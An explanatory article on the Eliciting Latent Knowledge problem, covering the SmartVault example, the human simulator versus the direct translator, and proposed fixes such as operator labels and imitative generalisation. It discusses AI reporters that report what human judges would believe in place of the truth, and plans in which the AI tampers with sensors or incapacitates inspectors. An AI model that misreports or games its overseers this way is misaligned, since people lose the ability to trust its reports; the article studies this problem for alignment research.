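# Learned reporters that predict human judgements instead of the true state of the world

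## The problem: asking a model about things people cannot check

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot observe. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and put it in the form researchers still discuss. The paper was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then a two-person organisation working on alignment theory. "Latent" means hidden from the person who asks. The fact may also be hidden from the AI, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out, but the AI may still be much better than the person at inferring it.

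People usually teach a model to answer questions by giving it examples with answers that people have written or approved. In *AI alignment research links*, Holden Karnofsky explains that a model trained this way may learn to answer as a human judge would, rather than truthfully. The two kinds of answer differ only when the judge does not understand what is going on.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explore the problem with one imaginary example. An owner keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room) that can combine in complicated ways to stop a burglary. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot work out which combination of actuators would stop a skilled thief, so an AI controls them.

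The core of this AI is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. It is trained to predict the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People judge the predicted videos by whether they show the diamond on its pedestal. Another model learns to imitate these judgements, so the system can score many more videos than people could watch. The vault then searches through action sequences and executes the one whose predicted video scores best. The design is attractive because people can judge a plan by its outcome even when they cannot follow its steps.

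But action sequences are scored on how the video looks, and the owner cares about the diamond. Some sequences might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or might interfere with the camera. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the problem, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI's search selects for good-looking video, and the photograph looks as good as the diamond. If stopping the thief is hard and covering the lens is easy, the search will tend to find actions that end with the photograph over the lens.

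Christiano and colleagues favour adding more cameras, which would help, but they do not rely on this for two reasons. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat every sensor at once, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position. Sending a person to look has the same problem, because a human inspector is one more sensor. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

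Their alternative is to use information the predictor already has. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show the diamond after the thief has taken it. For a long and complicated plan, such a forecast is very hard to get right by accident. The predictor's computation must somehow represent the photograph on the lens, or it would have forecast an empty pedestal. In this limited sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an answer based on that information, the owner could reject the plan without learning how the trick worked.

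### The reporter and the baseline strategy

The reporter is the part that answers questions. In the simplest design, it is a second output, or "head", attached to the predictor. The predictor first computes a representation of what is happening, then turns it into a video. The reporter uses the same representation to produce answers in ordinary language.

A reporter needs training examples, but people cannot supply reliable ones for the cases that matter most, because when a plan is too intricate for them to follow, many of their answers about it will be wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore begin with what they consider the obvious approach, the baseline strategy. A weak AI operates the vault with plans simple enough for people to see everything that happens. It sometimes tries to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. People answer questions about these cases,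 and developers train the reporter to match the answers. The developers then ask the reporter the same questions about the strong AI's plans and hope that it answers those honestly too.

The hope seems reasonable because the predictor already has an account of the situation, and putting that account into words may be the most natural way to answer questions. A reporter that does this is a direct translator. But the training data contain only human judgements about videos and actions, so a reporter could match them equally well by working out what a person would believe after seeing the video. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter a human simulator. Asked about the photograph on the lens, it would say that the diamond is safe.

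### Bayes nets and conditioning

To argue about which reporter training will produce, one needs some picture of how the predictor and the people reason. Christiano and colleagues assume that both use a Bayes net. This is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow marks a direct dependence, with no path of arrows leading back to its start. In a very small net for the vault, an arrow might run from "theft" to "diamond on the pedestal", another from "theft" to "photograph over the lens", and one from each of those to "video shows a diamond". Every node carries a table giving the probability of its values for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

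P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Conditioning on an observation means discarding every state of affairs that disagrees with it and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose there is a theft on 100 of 10,000 nights, and one thief in a hundred covers the camera lens with a photograph of the diamond. The video then shows a diamond on the 9,900 quiet nights and on one night of theft, so someone who sees a diamond on the video should lower the probability of theft from 1 in 100 to 1 in 9,901. Now suppose the vault has carried out an unusual sequence of actions, after which nine nights in ten end with a theft and a photograph and the tenth is quiet. For someone who understands what those actions do, the diamond on the video is no evidence, because it would appear in either case, and the probability of theft stays at nine in ten. Someone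 who sees the same actions but does not understand them would still put the probability at 1 in 9,901.

The predictor conditions on the first part of the video and the actions, computes probabilities for everything else in its Bayes net, and uses them to predict the rest of the video. The human labelers see the whole video and the actions, and condition on both in their own Bayes net. The two nets may share no nodes except those for the video and the actions. For example, a person may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space.

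Real neural networks are much messier than this, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that some reasoning about some parts of the world could plausibly work this way, and that it would be odd for a good training strategy to fail just because the predictor was tidy. That seems a sound reason to reject strategies that fail in the tidy case, but it is little help in estimating how often a real system would fail in the same way.

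### Why the training loss cannot choose

A training loss is a number that measures how far a model's answers fall from the labels, averaged over the training cases. For a model f, inputs x₁ to xₙ and labels y₁ to yₙ it has the form

L(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where ℓ is the penalty for a single answer. Only the model's outputs on the training inputs enter the formula. If another model g gives the same output as f on every one of them, then L(f) = L(g), however wildly the two differ elsewhere. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce the loss, will still end up somewhere, but the loss does not settle where. That depends on the network's design, its starting point and the kinds of function that it reaches easily. Further examples of the same easy sort leave the tie in place. Breaking it through the data takes a case on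 which f and g disagree, with a label that favours the right one.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of developers who try to train a truthful model on questions about what happens if you break a mirror or step on a crack in the pavement. They mark as correct the reply that nothing happens and that anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. The model may learn to give this reply to every question, including one about sticking a fork into an electrical socket. Adding the socket question to the training data rules out that behaviour, but countless other unintended rules still fit the data. The rule "say what the questioner believes" is unusually hard to remove because the questioner wrote all the labels, so the rule matches even the mistaken ones, which truthful answers would not.

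Such ties also occur in practice. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that perform about equally well on data like their training data but behave differently on other data. It concludes that scores on familiar data do not reliably predict which model will do well elsewhere. So a reporter's perfect record on obvious vault burglaries is weak evidence that it will report subtle ones correctly.

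### What counts as a failure

Christiano and colleagues run their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a situation in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to defeat the strategy, even if it is unlikely, as long as it is coherent and physically possible. They chose this strict rule because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. The builder's finished system must also predict about as well as the original and need only a little more computation to train.

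A wrong answer counts as a win for the breaker only if the breaker can argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it had the information to do better. A good sign that the model understands the question is that it can predict how people would use the relevant words in a wide range of hypothetical cases. The best sign that it had the information is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but answers that the event did not take place. The reporter that answers that the diamond is safe meets all three conditions. It understands "diamond" and "in the room", the diamond is gone, and the predicted video is accurate only because the predictor took the photograph into account.

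The reporter only has to avoid answers that are "plainly wrong", which excludes philosophical puzzles. For example, an AI's model of the world might contain only shifting physical fields and no lasting objects. If someone asks it whether the chair in the corner is the one that stood there a minute ago, it should still say yes, although nothing in its model is quite a chair. But if somebody has swapped the chair for a lookalike, "yes, nothing has happened to it" is plainly wrong. Similarly, if an AI assembles a strawberry out of atoms, Christiano and colleagues do not mind how it answers when asked whether the thing is really a strawberry, but they would mind if it said that the strawberry came from a plant. They want the reporter to give a warning whenever the ordinary explanation of what people see is false.

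*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not define knowledge. Its informal tests are whether some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and whether the model predicts well because of that feature. Beyond that, it relies on human judgement. Friedl and colleagues have since given a formal account that treats an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment. The lack of a precise definition matters little in clear cases such as a missing diamond, but it would matter for a strategy that failed only in doubtful cases.

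### Where the worry came from

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked for years on a closely related problem called ontology identification, which means matching the concepts in an AI's model of the world to the concepts people use. Christiano and colleagues credit them for this work. Christiano, whom the podcast AXRP (2021) introduced as a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team, came to the problem by considering a more ominous possibility, that gradient descent might produce an agent skilled at choosing actions for their consequences. He looked for ways to learn what such an agent knows without training the agent itself. The most obvious obstacle was that people might be unable to use that knowledge because it was not expressed in their own concepts. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) imagines a model that predicts very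 well what a person, Alice, will say next. Anyone can check its predictions against what Alice says. But to make them, the model may have built up a detailed picture of her thoughts, and nobody can check its answers about those.

Several blog posts in 2021 turned this into a question about training. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the baseline strategy and predates the SmartVault example. An AI is trained to make money for its owner and to answer questions, but the training answers cover only questions that people can answer reliably. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner wants to hear about the merger. Christiano feared that the AI would learn to predict human answers instead of reporting what it believes. Where the training answers were mistaken, training would reward it for predicting them. An AI that already predicts people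 for other purposes could also reuse that machinery, whereas honest reporting might require new machinery to turn its internal account into language. According to Christiano, a large share of optimistic machine learning researchers expected sufficiently capable models to generalise honestly, while many alignment researchers thought the whole project hopeless.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* argues that the problem can arise even when the AI has no other use for a model of people. The AI's concepts differ from theirs, and a full translation between the two may be long and complicated. A shorter way to answer in human terms is to predict the video and then work out what a person would conclude from it, but this gives false answers if the camera has been hacked. Christiano did not believe that people think in the simple way the post assumes, but offered the case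 as an example of a difficulty that more realistic cases would share. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, by a collaborator, examines one of Christiano's proposed remedies and identifies numerous problems with it, along with patches for some of them.

The Alignment Research Center drew this work together in a December 2021 report. *ARC's first technical report* called the problem central to alignment and named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Christiano gave perhaps even odds that a solution for the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still explains the problem in terms of the direct translator and the human simulator.

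### Plans that people cannot follow

The diamond stands in for cases with higher stakes. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI systems building a factory in Tanzania so complicated that no human can tell whether it is making tiny drones designed to kill everyone. People would need the answer to a mundane question about what the factory produces, and the systems that planned it would have that answer.

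Giving people all the data would not be enough. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends a human all the data from its camera and its LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. The human cannot interpret the LiDAR points, but the drone uses them to infer the shape and distance of the objects around it.

People could refuse to build systems that choose plans nobody understands, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that everyone would refuse if such systems turned out to be very effective. They think people who expect things to go well are relying on the hope that either honest reporting will prove easy in practice, perhaps through the baseline strategy itself, or weaker AI systems, working on tasks broken into pieces people can check, will suffice until someone finds a more lasting solution. Either might prove true. Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, also thought it unclear how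 much the problem would matter in practice. He worried that it could be hard to notice, since a model that had learned to predict judges' answers could pass many of the tests they set.

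## Two reporters that give the same answers in training

When the owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the predictor has already computed probabilities for everything in its Bayes net, including the rest of the video. The direct translator and the human simulator could both use anything in the net to answer, but they use different parts.

### From the predictor's variables to an answer

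The direct translator converts the predictor's relevant variables into values for the variables in the human Bayes net, then answers from those values as a person would. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the conversion with the diamond's location, which the human Bayes net represents with a single variable and the predictor represents across points in space. Without needing to look at the video, the translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then sets the human variable to the place that contains that point. If the diamond is very far away, it sets the variable to "out of the country".

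The human simulator conditions the human Bayes net only on the actions, the first part of the video and the predictor's forecast of the rest, as a person would after watching. It then answers from the result. The predictor's variables for the thief and the photograph affect the answer only through the forecast video.

After the unusual actions described earlier, nine nights in ten end with a theft and a photograph over the lens. The direct translator reports a 90% probability of theft, the same as the predictor's. The human simulator reports 1 in 9,901, as a person who does not understand the actions would. If the thief had left the camera alone, the video would show an empty pedestal and both reporters would report a theft.

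| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera alone | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes up a photograph crookedly | The diamond, with the edge of a sheet of paper | No | No |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens perfectly | The diamond | No | Yes |

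The baseline strategy trains the reporter only on cases like the first three. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which it only looks safe. The predicted video is identical in both, so the human simulator must give the same answer for both, while the direct translator can say yes for the first and no for the second. The simulator also reads the actions, so this holds only if a person couldn't use them to tell the two worlds apart.

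Christiano and colleagues also describe a version closer to real machine learning. The predictor encodes its account of events as a vector of numbers, z, and a decoder turns z into video. The reporter receives the question and z. A direct translator answers from z itself, while a human simulator must recover the video from z and then reason about it as a person would.

### The same difference in symbols

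In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano writes the two reporters as formulas. A person's model of the world consists of a set S of possible histories, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives what the camera would show in each. The AI has its own versions, S′, P′ and O′. A further function, Answer, turns a distribution over human histories into a reply to a question q. If the camera shows ω, then

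HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer is the human simulator, which updates the person's model on what the camera shows. IntendedAnswer is the direct translator, which updates the AI's model and then translates the result into human terms using c, a map from the AI's histories to human ones.

The human simulator also connects the two models, but it goes by way of the camera:

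c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

Let REAL′ be a history in the AI's model in which there is a cat in the room, and FAKE′ one in which somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat. The map c sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, the corresponding histories in the human model, while the map c\* sends both to REAL. People know that cameras can be hacked, so their model contains FAKE, but they have no reason to think of it when the picture looks normal. The two maps agree on histories where the camera works and people read it correctly, so both fit training data from those histories equally well.

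Nobody has said in general what c should be. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot specify it precisely or even say why it should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor and the person both forecast well because their models correspond in some way to the world, so a translation should go from the predictor's variables to the world and then to the human variables. This translation will lose some information. If the predictor tracks bacteria and the person knows only that Alice is ill and that illnesses are unpredictable, even a perfect translation will present the effects of the bacteria as chance.

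Christiano thought the extra work of specifying c could make honest answers harder to learn than answers reached through the camera. But he called the argument shaky and thought it needed testing on specific examples.

### A world made of cells

An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the most detailed example, set in a world simple enough for both reporters to be short programs. The world is the Game of Life, a grid in which every cell is either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells die or stay dead.

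The predictor has learned these rules. It has a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid, each of which gives the state of every cell at every step. It conditions this distribution on what it has observed.

The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. They infer objects from these counts, much as people in our world infer an apple from a shiny red blob. They recognise five kinds of object, which the example labels A to E, and put everything else into two categories, Active and Stable. An A has size 4 and stays still, while a D has size 5 and moves diagonally. If a D is at (4, 10) at step 30, people expect it to be at (5, 11) at step 34. They also know roughly where objects come from. For instance, Active matter throws off a D on about 2% of steps, and two objects that collide become Active. A D is really a five-cell pattern called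 a glider, but these people don't know that it is made of cells.

Every question asks how likely it is that an object k is at location l at time t. If w is a history of cells and h a history of objects, the two programs compute

Translator = Σ over w of P_AI(w) × [w has the cell pattern for k at l and t]

Simulator = Σ over w of P_AI(w) × Σ over h of P_human(h | counts in w) × [h has k at l and t]

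where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, and P_AI is the predictor's distribution after it has taken the observations into account. Both programs go through the predictor's histories and weight each one by its probability. For each history, the translator looks up the pattern for a D in a dictionary and checks whether those cells are there. The simulator reduces the history to block counts, works out what objects a person would infer from the counts, and adds up the probability of the object histories that have a D in the right place.

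For a lone glider crossing empty space, the two programs should agree, because the glider produces exactly the counts that make people think of a D. Xu's *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier draft of the example, describes a case in which they give different answers. The people in this case know only gliders, "still life" that never changes and "soup" that churns unpredictably. If some soup regulates itself so that its cell counts stay constant, people will take it for still life. When the predictor is 90% sure that a region contains this soup, the translator will report soup with a probability of 90%, but the simulator will report still life.

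Xu also describes how such a mistake could do harm. People send a glider through a region to test whether it contains any cells, and they protect the glider's path with thick walls of still life. An adversary turns part of a wall into self-regulating soup, which gets through and interferes with the glider. The human simulator reports that the walls are intact, so people trust the test result.

In Xu's version, people label the training data with hindsight. They might answer whether a patch will be soup or still life in 100 frames after seeing what happened. The AI therefore has to learn the real rules of the world, because human rules of thumb do not forecast well enough to match the labels. But it does not have to become a direct translator. Hindsight only gives people more counts to look at, and the AI can forecast those counts and interpret them as a person would.

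### What each program costs

Christiano and colleagues use the example to compare the length of the two programs and the amount of computation each takes. They assume that counting cells and checking whether a history contains something are both simple operations. The translator's length then depends on its dictionary of cell patterns, and the simulator's on its account of how objects behave.

If every object in the same world were made of more cells, the dictionary would grow in proportion, because it has to specify the whole of each pattern. The human account contains facts such as how fast an E travels and how often Active matter emits one. It does not mention individual cells, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to grow more slowly. For example, if the dictionary needed one bit per cell and the human account took 5,000 bits whatever the size of the objects, the translator would be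 the shorter program when the patterns had fewer than 5,000 cells in total, and the simulator would be shorter when they had more.

The argument about computation is similar. The translator has to compare every cell in its pattern with the grid to find an object, while the simulator has to check whether the counts fit each possible history of objects. Christiano and colleagues assume that people in a world of larger objects would count over larger blocks, so the number of counts to check would grow more slowly than the number of cells. If the objects are large enough, the simulator may be shorter and faster than the translator, and a penalty on length or computation would then favour the wrong reporter.

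This is enough for a breaker, who needs only one coherent case, but it depends on some convenient assumptions. A large pattern made by repeating a small one could have a short dictionary entry. If people kept their blocks the same size, larger objects would cover more blocks and the simulator would have more to check. Human inference also takes a lot of computation, since the program as written goes through every possible history of objects. That computation need not grow with the number of cells, but it could mean that the translator would still need less computation than the simulator until the objects are enormous.

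### Where the simulator gets its model of people

A human simulator needs a model of how people reason. It could learn one during its own training or reuse the one the predictor already has. Such reuse is an example of weight sharing, in which the same network parameters serve two purposes.

Christiano first considered an AI that could predict its training answers by reusing what it already understands about people. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, this AI watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next. If it understands the world well enough to foresee that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow, it probably also understands the people who write its training answers. To predict those answers, it only has to find the part of its world model that represents what goes into the training set, whereas answering honestly requires extra machinery for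 translation.

He illustrates the difference with made-up numbers. The world model takes a trillion bits, honest answering takes another 10,000, and predicting human answers takes another 1,000. The world model is the same in both cases, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. If training favours simpler models and each extra bit halves a model's chances, the honest model is 2^9,000 times less likely than the one that predicts human answers.

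By the time they wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues had come to regard a reporter that learns its own model of people as a harder case than one that reuses the predictor's. Even if developers stop the reporter from reusing what the predictor knows about people, it can still learn about them from its training answers, and this may still be easier than learning to translate. To prevent that, developers would need a method that relies on something other than simplicity. Such a method would probably prevent reuse as well, because the two kinds of simulator behave alike in most other respects. The case without reuse also needs fewer assumptions, since it can arise even when the predictor has no model of people, as in the Game of Life example.

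Christiano and colleagues also considered whether the direct translator might benefit when the predictor contains a model of people. A translator contains a lot of information about how people use words, which could shorten the description of the people in the predictor, so the predictor and translator together might take fewer bits than expected. They doubt that this would help much, because the human simulator describes how people answer questions just as well and may be simpler.

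Their choice of the harder case makes sense for people looking for a method that always works, but it is less useful as a forecast. They think reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter train together, so the human simulators in practice may mostly be of the kind they set aside.

### A fault of structure or of interpretation

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the real fault of a "human simulator" is that the reporter reasons for itself instead of consulting the predictor, not that it is trying to please people, even though the name suggests this. In the post's example, developers train an AI with no predictor directly on questions that people can answer, and the answers contain no mistakes. This AI would probably learn to work out the answers rather than predict what people think, since predicting people adds a step. But it would still fail on much harder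 questions, because its training would not have taught it how to answer them.

On this view, the predictor is meant to supply knowledge that human labels cannot. It learns from sensor data, so human understanding does not limit what it can learn. The reporter benefits only if it uses this knowledge, and if the predictor is large and its concepts are strange, reasoning independently may be easier. A reporter that reasons independently need not reason exactly as people do. The human simulator is one of many such reporters that would correctly answer every question people can answer and then fail on harder ones.

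This diagnosis fits the Game of Life example well, since the simulator there has no goal of pleasing anyone and just makes the wrong inference. But it is incomplete, because a reporter that reuses the predictor's model of people does consult the predictor and still gives the wrong answer. The post touches on this when it notes that the predictor may contain information about what people think, which may be easier to translate than the full truth.

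So it also matters how the reporter interprets what it finds in the predictor. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. Suppose developers could guarantee that the reporter always uses some dictionary to match words to parts of the predictor, and never misreports what it finds there. Training would still reward any dictionary that made the teacher's answers true. If eggs and diamonds behaved alike in all the training cases, "diamond" might end up matched to the predictor's representation of eggs. More varied questions would probably expose that mistake. But a dictionary could also match "the diamond is in the room" to the predictor's variable for whether the teacher believes that it is. More varied questions would not expose this dictionary, because it fits every answer the teacher will ever give, including the mistaken ones.

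A reporter could even work out what the teacher would say to each question and then look for a new interpretation of the predictor that made this answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, is true under some interpretation. The comparison with a neural network is loose, because the interpretation may need infinitely many objects and a network has only finitely many parts. But a finite list of simple factual answers does not need infinitely many objects, so this difference does not rule out the strategy.

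Training seems unlikely to produce this particular reporter, because making up the dictionary takes extra work and does not change the answers. The example is more useful as a warning that "translate faithfully" is an incomplete instruction. People who speak a foreign language can correct someone learning it, but nothing in ordinary reporter training corrects a misreading of the predictor. One proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the judgements of experts who study what the parts of a network represent, so that a good answer must depend on how the predictor works.

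### When a direct translator misleads

Even a reporter that translates correctly can report only what the predictor tracks. Suppose a plan takes permanent control of all the sensors and feeds them the footage they would have recorded if the vault had done nothing. The real diamond then no longer affects the video, so an efficient predictor could stop tracking it and use the same variable for the diamond in the fake footage, which behaves as the real one would have. When asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator would read this variable and say yes, even if a thief had since taken the real diamond.

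The owner could ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor should have that information, because it can safely ignore the real diamond only if it has information that the fake footage will continue. But a plan might instead involve building an AI more capable than the predictor. A chess player can be sure of losing to Magnus Carlsen without being able to predict his moves. Similarly, the predictor might confidently predict that the other AI will keep the video looking normal without modelling how. It might then have no variable for tampering, and the owner would have to ask whether the plan involved building an AI that could tamper with the sensors. In each case, the right question would reveal the problem, but the owner has to think of it.

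Neither case is a failure by Christiano and colleagues' standard, because a predictor that has stopped tracking the diamond has no knowledge of where it is. But another part of the system may have that knowledge. In the simplest SmartVault, a brute-force search with no knowledge of its own picks the actions. A trained planner, however, might choose actions because of an effect that the predictor never works out, much as a plagiarist knows where a passage came from when a reader cannot tell. Christiano and colleagues say that in practice they would want to elicit the knowledge of every learned model involved in the search. Building the planner, the predictor and the reporter on top of the same large network could make this easier, because the reporter would have access to most of what the planner uses.

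## Training on labels from people who know more than the observer

Changing the training data is one way to break the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues looked for cases that the observer would get wrong but someone else could label correctly.

### An operator who tries to fool the observers

Whoever chose the actions is the obvious person to ask for labels. A trusted human operator runs the SmartVault by hand and tries to fool human observers, and developers train the reporter on the operator's answers instead of the observers'. The operator is no cleverer than the observers, and Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone shares one Bayes net, but the operator planned the attack and so knows where to look for it.

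Suppose that people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the vault's camera if they searched long enough. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds an attack on number 9. An observer who sees the video and the actions thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates the observer will also report that the camera is working. The operator labels the camera as hacked, so training penalises this reporter.

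The direct translator reports the attack as long as the predictor has detected it. The operator may occasionally fool the predictor too, and training will then penalise the direct translator for an honest mistake. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, whether or not it is true. Training on the operator's labels rewards true answers, so it favours honesty only where the predictor is right.

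Unfortunately, a reporter can do much better than any single observer while using only human concepts. It could check for all one hundred vulnerabilities and so find number 9. An ideal reporter would compute the exact probability of everything in the human Bayes net, given the video and the actions. No real reporter could do this. For example, an operator could encrypt a message that an observer with the same knowledge would need an exponentially long time to decipher. But the reporter only has to do the best inference it can.

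Christiano and colleagues argue that this best-effort reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will look normal after an attack through number 9, it must have identified the vulnerability. People have a concept of that vulnerability, so a reporter that makes the best inferences it can with human concepts should identify it too. If the predictor misses the attack, the direct translator will also give the wrong answer. The operator's label doesn't favour the direct translator in either case. The argument assumes that the reporter can reproduce the predictor's inferences inside the human Bayes net, which might take a lot of computation.

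The two reporters give different answers when the strong AI finds an attack that a human operator could have found only by luck. For example, the attack might use physics that nobody understands to corrupt the camera's memory through its transistors, under conditions that look harmless. The human Bayes net has no variable for this effect. The best-effort reporter checks its hundred vulnerabilities, finds nothing, and may well report that the camera is working.

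That is enough to defeat the strategy under the worst-case rule, but training on operators' labels could still help a lot in practice. A reporter trained on observers' labels may miss any attack that an observer would overlook, while one trained on operators' labels should catch most attacks that a person could devise. Christiano and colleagues expect even the simplest approaches to be part of a practical attempt.

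### Assistants that extend human understanding

If people have no concept of the transistor effect, perhaps AI systems could teach it to them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people revise their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants would do most of this work, because people working alone might not keep up with a fast-learning AI.

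The assistants must themselves be safe, and there are several proposals for training them. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants, and developers then train a better assistant to reproduce the combined answer. Both depend on breaking a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Either could fail in many ways, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants do science and honestly describe the results as well as they can. Once the assistants have explained the transistor effect, the operator can build an attack that uses it and label the result correctly, and a reporter limited to the original human concepts will get that case wrong.

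The counterexample is that science may need more computation than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent, which trained the predictor, keeps any adjustment that improves the forecasts, whether or not anyone can say what it means. Science proceeds by changes that people understand, and there is no obvious reason why it should be as efficient. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A more powerful successor might take far less computation to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

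The builder may use only a little extra computation, because if honesty required a lot, somebody would have a reason to leave it out. With so little computation, the assistants may convey only part of what the predictor has learned. A reporter could then do best-effort inference in the best Bayes net that people can learn to understand within that limit. It would match the better-informed operator on every training case but miss an attack that relies on what the assistants didn't convey.

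This is the weakest of the counterexamples, because it depends on a comparison of costs that Christiano and colleagues do not try to measure. They concede that someone might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. The counterexample would also matter less to a developer willing to pay several times as much for an honest reporter, unless the cost gap kept growing as the predictors improved.

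### Searching for the beliefs that predict best

If gradient descent is the cheaper way to learn, people could use it to find out what they themselves ought to believe. This is the idea of imitative generalisation, which searches for the change to human beliefs that would lead to the best predictions. For a proposed change z to the human Bayes net, the search maximises something like

score(z) = log P_H(z) + Σᵢ log P_H(videoᵢ | actionsᵢ, z)

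Here P_H(z) is how plausible people find the change before they look at the data. The other term is the probability that people who had adopted the change would give to the videos the camera recorded. A change that seems a thousand times less plausible than another is chosen over it only if it makes the recorded videos more than a thousand times as probable.

Nobody could try millions of changes to their Bayes net one by one to see how well each works. Developers would instead train a model to predict the forecasts a person would make after any given change, then use it to search for the best change. That person would have AI assistants, because the best change may be too large to understand unaided. An operator using the best Bayes net found would then run the vault and label the results. If this worked, people would get the best net that the computation can find, and a reporter limited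 to what science could have taught them would make mistakes in training.

Christiano and colleagues consider this more speculative than debate or amplification, but they again assume that the technical difficulties can be overcome. The remaining problem is ontology mismatch. The search was meant to add some transistor physics and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged, but the score rewards only plausibility and accurate forecasts of the video. If the net that forecasts best has no variable for the diamond, the operator can use it to predict what the camera will show but not to tell whether the diamond is there. Such a net may lose points because people find it implausible, but that penalty is fixed, while the reward for better forecasts grows with every video in the data. The search might also keep a variable named "diamond" but change what it stands for, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

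Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither more detailed than ours nor more general, and may not look like concepts at all. They noted in 2021 that researchers who looked inside large language models recognised some of the computation but failed to recognise much of it. The models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet, or some of their thinking may have no short explanation. Christiano and colleagues also describe mismatches in physics, where people think in terms of solid objects and the AI in terms of atoms, or people think in terms of particles and the AI in terms of vibrating strings. They find these examples useful but don't expect them to occur. They can also imagine an AI that makes long-range forecasts from strange principles of sociology without representing what an individual person wants.

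There may still be a way forward, because understanding an existing net could be much easier than discovering it. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code, a computer to run it, and a program to display the result as video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules without the code, but by running it we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it.

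Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would recognise the right match for any net they might be given, because saying that people would know it when they saw it is not enough to train a reporter. They don't have such a description, and without one, people are back to the baseline strategy, which risks producing the human simulator. They therefore concluded that better data would not be enough by itself, and that training must also include something that favours the direct translator when both reporters fit the data.

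### Treating statements as evidence

Scientist AI, a more recent proposal, would keep the diamond represented in the model by using sentences as the variables. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others set out the design in 2025, and LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal, is developing it. The design also doesn't rely on a better-informed labeller. The model treats what people say as evidence to explain, and is supposed to infer whether they were right.

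The method begins by rewriting the training data, a step LawZero calls contextualisation. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, contrast "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". The second sentence can be true even if Newton had no apple. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a technical version in which every record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, and where and when. Most text is recorded as communication acts.

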